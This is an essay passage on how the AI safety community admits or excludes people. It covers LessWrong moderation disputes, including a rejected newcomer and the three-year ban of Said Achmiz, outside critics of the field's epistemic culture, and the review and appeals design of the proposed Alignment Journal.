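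The organisers of the Alignment Journal had the same difficulty, although they were trying to reach academics. A reader of their first announcement thought phrases such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact" made it sound written for LessWrong users. The organisers replied that this was just how they tended to talk, and promised to use more conventional language.

Personal contacts matter most where nobody has time to assess strangers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing people for his team, Dovetail, told Transformer that taking someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a random person from the internet. This is reasonable for one small team, but if every small team does it, strangers have to prove themselves to each one, while people with friends in the field may never have to.

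Training programmes such as MATS give strangers a way to become known. But Transformer reports that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's.

Contacts are easier to make in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field lives and researchers often share offices, homes and friends. Chris Leong, who has compiled a guide to AI safety entrepreneurship, strongly recommended that a LessWrong user spend time in the Bay Area, or failing that in London, to understand the field better. People who can't afford the rent or get a visa can't follow this advice. An open forum helps them most, since they can post from anywhere.

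Even researchers admitted to every restricted space, including the Alignment Forum, can be unable to speak because their employers control what they publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and blog posts before publication, that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

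### A newcomer who was banned

One user described on the EA Forum how the LessWrong team had rejected their post and then banned them. The user had proposed a way to measure whether an AI system is aligned and wanted criticism of it. They contacted the team through the site's chat button, and a moderator continued the conversation in private messages.

By the user's account, the first feedback was that the post was too simple. They added detail, were told it was too complex, and simplified it again. The moderator then said they had an "overall policy of not reading it in enough detail to make the call", and did not expect to approve any version as a first post. When the conversation stopped, the user emailed the team and got no answer. They then raised it in an open thread, which led to the ban.

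The rejection itself was probably right. An EA Forum reader who skimmed the post found its ideas scattered and hard to follow. The user thanked the reader, agreed that the paragraphs were poorly ordered, and said they would have simplified the post if LessWrong had given them that feedback. They also accepted that they might be completely wrong and wanted someone to tell them so in terms they could understand.

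The moderators' side is known mainly from the lines the user quoted and from the team's 2023 advice to make a first post easy to judge. The team had also warned that it would hold posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many of them. One moderator would let people break good rules of writing only after they had shown they could follow them. The user guessed that they were supposed to publish something simpler first, but had little interest in writing "something random just to unlock my account", since the proposal was their reason for joining.

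Both sides would have saved time if the moderator had refused the proposal firmly at the start, because each round of feedback suggested that another draft might succeed. Moderators find such refusals hard to write. In 2023, one wondered whether to encourage the author of a poor first post about AI to improve it, or to say that not everyone is cut out for this work.

The user asked how many others had been treated similarly. LessWrong's public section of rejected posts answers this only in part, because it doesn't include private exchanges or applicants who gave up.

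### Old objections and basic disagreements

LessWrong's moderators have tried to distinguish between people who question a basic assumption and people who repeat an objection that others have already answered. A draft explanation for rejected authors welcomed the first group. Its examples of answered objections were that a computer can't do harm because people can unplug it, and that the no-free-lunch theorems in mathematics make general intelligence impossible. The draft's author said the community had spent hundreds or thousands of hours on such arguments, and that newcomers should read the answers and return once they were confident they had something different to say.

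This is a fair rule if newcomers can find the answers. Readers suggested that moderators treat a repeated objection as a duplicate and link to the earlier discussion, or that the site keep a few long pages listing its most common disagreements. One reader said this would take a lot of work because critics each describe their target slightly differently, so nobody had indexed their criticism consistently.

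A more serious difficulty is that the community itself decides which objections it has answered. As in Trammell's ten-step argument, the people who stay could sincerely believe that every objection has been answered, while those who left would disagree.

One moderator acknowledged that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that the hazards of groupthink were obvious, but wrote that much criticism was careless or repeated old arguments. Moderators could test their judgement by showing some rejected criticisms, along with the standard answers, to researchers who don't share the site's views. If those researchers often found the answers inadequate, the moderators would know they had been treating open questions as settled.

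A 2023 dispute over LessWrong's rules shows why it matters who was kept out of a discussion. Readers had proposed that the site adopt one user's essay on good discussion as a guide for newcomers. Said Achmiz, a prolific critic on the site, objected that the essay's author had banned several of its critics from commenting on it, so nobody could trust that the rules had been properly scrutinized. Habryka and another moderator agreed that any official version would need a page where everyone could comment.

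### Critics from outside

Some critics focus more on how the field forms its beliefs than on who can post. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself by analysing its web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions.

They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and threats to human survival had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Members carry the resulting ideas into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where they affect how other people think about AI.

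They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who wants to know whether her field does harm. She joins a campus group, reads its recommended books, finds the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading the forums' safety papers in her spare time. Nobody in this story turns anyone away, but a community can become uniform just by helping the people it already attracts. Removing barriers to entry may therefore not make it more varied.

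The study is better evidence about how people become insiders than about how many outsiders the field lost. Much of it would also describe other sciences, which have their own student groups, conferences and prizes. Ahmed and colleagues want people to understand this culture so they can evaluate the community's claims, but the culture behind a forecast can't show whether the forecast is wrong, so someone still has to check the claims themselves.

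Someone posted the study's abstract and introduction on LessWrong, where none of the three comments took up the argument. One reader found the text hard to read and couldn't identify its main point, the person who had posted it replied that they hadn't written it, and the remaining comment was about formatting. Tech Policy Press's *Contesting AI Safety* used the study in a wider criticism of the idea that dangers are inherent in AI, whatever people do with it.

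Other researchers have described more specific harms of isolation. Transformer reported that specialists in language processing complained that many newcomers to interpretability research did not engage with mainstream academic venues and so tended to reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper that criticises research on scheming. The paper notes that a small, overlapping set of people produced most of this research, and compares the risk of bias with mistakes in the study of ape language 50 years ago.

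Transformer depends on the network it was criticising, since it disclosed that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a major donor to AI safety. This makes the criticism somewhat more credible, because the writers had little to gain by exaggerating it.

*AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023) is about who sets the research agenda. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting head of the White House's science policy office. They pointed out that AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products, and that the UK had just put £100 million into a new taskforce. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could truly limit the dangers. Lazar has explained this as studying the risks of AI systems within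 the wider social systems they belong to.

The complaint is partly about what "AI safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition that includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They argue that this definition conflicts with at least two trends in how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. Under the simple definition, a study of unfair lending software would belong at a safety workshop, but an organiser with a narrower definition may reject it as irrelevant without judging its quality.

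In November 2023, Lazar helped to run a two-day workshop where safety researchers met people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, described in Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). Organisers can therefore use selection to bring in disagreement as well as to keep it out. They had not reached everyone, though. Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, one of the hosts, reported that much work on AI safety left out community advocacy groups, which might have significant knowledge to offer.

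Defenders of the field reply that the public can read alignment discussion more easily than most academic work. Transformer accepts that researchers often share their work without paywalls and discuss it vigorously, though only in select circles. This is a strong answer to the charge of secrecy. Ahmed and colleagues studied public forums, among other things, and could not have examined private channels in the same way. But Lazar and Nelson wanted a say in what governments and companies treat as safety research, and reading a forum doesn't provide one.

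### The ban of Said Achmiz

Achmiz, the critic in the dispute over rules, was an insider who had used LessWrong since before its relaunch. In August 2025 Habryka, the team's head, banned him for three years. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) wrote that he had spent about a hundred hours almost every year since the relaunch trying to change how Achmiz commented.

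Habryka credited Achmiz with shaping LessWrong's culture as much as almost anyone. When Habryka asked people about that culture, more than half the time they gave one of two descriptions. Some valued the site because it forced them to get their arguments together. Others found posting unrewarding because commenters tore apart some minor point and implied that the author was stupid. Habryka thought both descriptions were true, and that Achmiz's comments had often contributed to both experiences.

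He complained that Achmiz would repeatedly ask a short, critical question, get a long answer from the author, and call it inadequate. If anyone asked what standard the answer had failed to meet, Achmiz would deny that he was passing judgement. Habryka guessed that a satisfactory answer takes about five times as long to write as the criticism, so one hour of questions could use up five hours of other people's time. Authors also felt unable to ignore Achmiz, who held that readers should consider an author ignorant for not answering a simple request for clarification. Moderators had said that authors had no duty to reply, but most readers never saw this.

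The team had tried milder measures. It asked Achmiz to stop implying that authors had to respond, then encouraged authors to ban him from their own posts, a power Habryka had announced years earlier in *New moderation tools and moderation guidelines*. Achmiz said that authors who used it deserved censure. In 2023 Arnold limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. In his verdict, *Moderation notes re: recent Said/Duncan threads*, Arnold listed Achmiz among the users who had drawn the most complaints, but also acknowledged his "many good qualities". A member of the team had suggested paying him between $10,000 and $100,000 to change his style or comment less. The final dispute began in July 2025, when an author banned Achmiz from his posts, and Achmiz and others called the author a coward.

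Habryka also argued for harsher penalties when offences are hard to detect. If someone gains *G* from an offence and has a probability *p* of being caught, the penalty must exceed *G/p* to deter them, which is ten times the gain if they are caught one time in ten. He thought this applied to aggression that a writer can plausibly deny.

But veiled aggression is hard to catch because it looks like a sincere question. The ambiguity that justifies a harsher penalty also makes moderators more likely to punish sincere users. Habryka partly answered this by saying he had relied on years of comments. He held users at least partly responsible when many people consistently read their comments differently from how they claimed to mean them, especially when the misreading helped them in a conflict.

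Achmiz objected that Habryka wrote as though Achmiz had failed to learn something, when he disagreed with the moderators about how a forum should work. Another user, commenting under *Banning Said Achmiz*, called the decision "a critical step backwards for this site". The longest objection, *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"*, came in May 2026 from a friend of Achmiz who had written over 100 posts for LessWrong. The friend argued that a site can't force people to improve their arguments unless commenters may point out every mistake, including minor ones.

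The friend also noticed that the unhappy authors Habryka described had not said the criticism was wrong. In one of his examples, an essayist claimed that his explanation of yeast would let readers make cider. Achmiz doubted it and cited instructions that warned of poor results from simple methods. Habryka presented the exchange as part of a harmful pattern without discussing whether Achmiz was right. This is the strongest objection, because a moderator who looks only at how criticism affects authors may remove a critic who is correct. A correct comment can still take more of an author's time than it is worth, as Habryka worried, but he would have made a better case by conceding which criticisms were sound.

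The friend thought that authors' power to ban Achmiz from their own posts should have been enough. Habryka had already tried relying on this and believed it failed because Achmiz attacked the people who used it. Habryka also said he was comfortable governing with few checks because the internet has many other places for discussion. The friend answered that in 2017 Habryka had endorsed the aim of making LessWrong the single place for its community's conversation. If the relaunch succeeded in that aim, people lose more by leaving than Habryka suggested.

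The disputes Habryka described were about standards of argument, so the ban is weak evidence that LessWrong excludes people for their views on AI. The case is more useful for showing what recourse banned users have. Habryka considered appointing impartial judges but decided that good ones would be expensive, that committee members rarely have enough at stake to work hard, and that panels mostly make decisions easier to defend. He promised to take at least a few days before banning any established user, to encourage colleagues to publish their disagreement, and almost always to let the banned person post a defence. Anyone still dissatisfied could try to persuade Yudkowsky or Lightcone's board to replace him, but beyond that, he wrote, "there is no higher appeals process".

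### Standards, deadlines and appeals

Publishing standards, with the kind of examples Hase asked for, is the easiest remedy. It would have helped him more than the user with the alignment measure, who had general advice but didn't know how it applied to their post.

The Alignment Forum's review queue has a deadline and gives one-sentence reasons, so people who submit posts aren't left without an answer. Workshop organisers who can't answer everyone could at least name a date after which applicants should assume they don't have a place. A standard message would take almost no effort and would let people make other plans.

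Appeals take more work and let in more bad submissions than one might expect. Suppose, with invented figures, that moderators receive 100 submissions, of which 20 are good. They reject 30% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones, or 6 good and 72 bad. If a third of each group appeals, and a second reader judges independently with the same accuracy, that person reads 26 submissions and, on average, accepts 1.4 good ones and 2.4 bad ones.

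The results improve if the first reader marks the submissions they are unsure about. Suppose they mark 15, including 4 of the good ones. A second reader would then accept 2.8 good submissions and 1.1 bad ones on average, with less reading. This also helps authors who are too discouraged to appeal. But the first reader won't mark a submission they are wrongly sure about, so appeals are still useful, provided a different person hears them.

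Organisers would do more for outside critics by commissioning replies from them or inviting them to speak. Lazar's workshop is one model. A forum could also ask a critic to write the strongest case against its members' views, then post it alongside the introductory reading, where newcomers would find it.

### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal may soon offer another venue to people whom a forum turns away or who don't want to publish on one. Its organisers think feedback on online forums is "extremely uneven and illegible". Experts get little credit for reviewing on forums, because universities regard the work as informal.

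The journal's solution is to pay reviewers and name them on the result. Under one proposed schedule, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, twice that for an excellent review, and $100 for each week they finished before a four-week deadline. A standard review of a 20-page paper, submitted a week early, would pay $600. The reviewer who wrote a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers would earn another $300.

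The journal would keep reviewers anonymous until it accepted a paper, when it would normally publish their names. Anyone whose paper was rejected would therefore not learn who had reviewed it. The organisers acknowledged that a reviewer could still unfairly get a good paper rejected without anyone finding out. Some reviewers, including most government employees, can't accept payment, so the journal may let them give the money to charity.

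The organisers tested paying reviewers at ODYSSEY, the 2025 edition of the ILIAD conference, at about $850 per paper. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to continue the discussion. The organisers described these results before they had paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the arrangement, so the trial provides little evidence about whether money improved the reviews.

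According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope* (2026), the journal began by inviting submissions. Its full board of eight senior editors hears appeals, and one of its seven advisers can act as an ombudsman who takes complaints about the editors. This gives authors more recourse than they have on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, at least formally.

It also excludes much of the empirical work that safety researchers now do, though some of that work can go to machine learning conferences. A submission should make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Editors will decline without review most papers that only report what researchers found inside a model, test a system's abilities without a theoretical advance, or survey a subject without deep synthesis.

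Critics such as Lazar and Nelson would have even less chance, because the journal is currently unlikely to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI. This is partly because a new journal has to earn academic respect. When a reader asked whether it would accept speculative philosophy, an organiser replied that each field needed a suitable editor, and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt the journal at the start.

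Authors must also first post their paper, under their own names, to one of five standard preprint archives, so editors and reviewers can see who wrote it. This may favour people with a reputation. A reader suggested discouraging worthless submissions by asking authors to stake money, which they would lose if the journal rejected their paper as rubbish. The organiser worried about how research institutions would react, so the reader proposed asking only independent researchers, who have no institution to pay for them.

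The journal is more welcoming in other ways. Its organisers want more negative results, including attempts to formalise an idea that failed for a clear reason. They are also building software to find errors that an editor can check. If it proves accurate, they may use it to return flawed papers automatically, with an explanation and an invitation to resubmit once the authors have considered the criticism and fixed any real problems. Authors could then resubmit without having to persuade a busy moderator to reopen the case.

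The organisers promised to publish the journal's turnaround times, reviewers' workloads and authors' satisfaction. They could also report what share of papers they accept from independent researchers and from people who have never published in the field. With those figures, outsiders could see whether the journal is giving newcomers a way in or mostly certifying people already known in the field.
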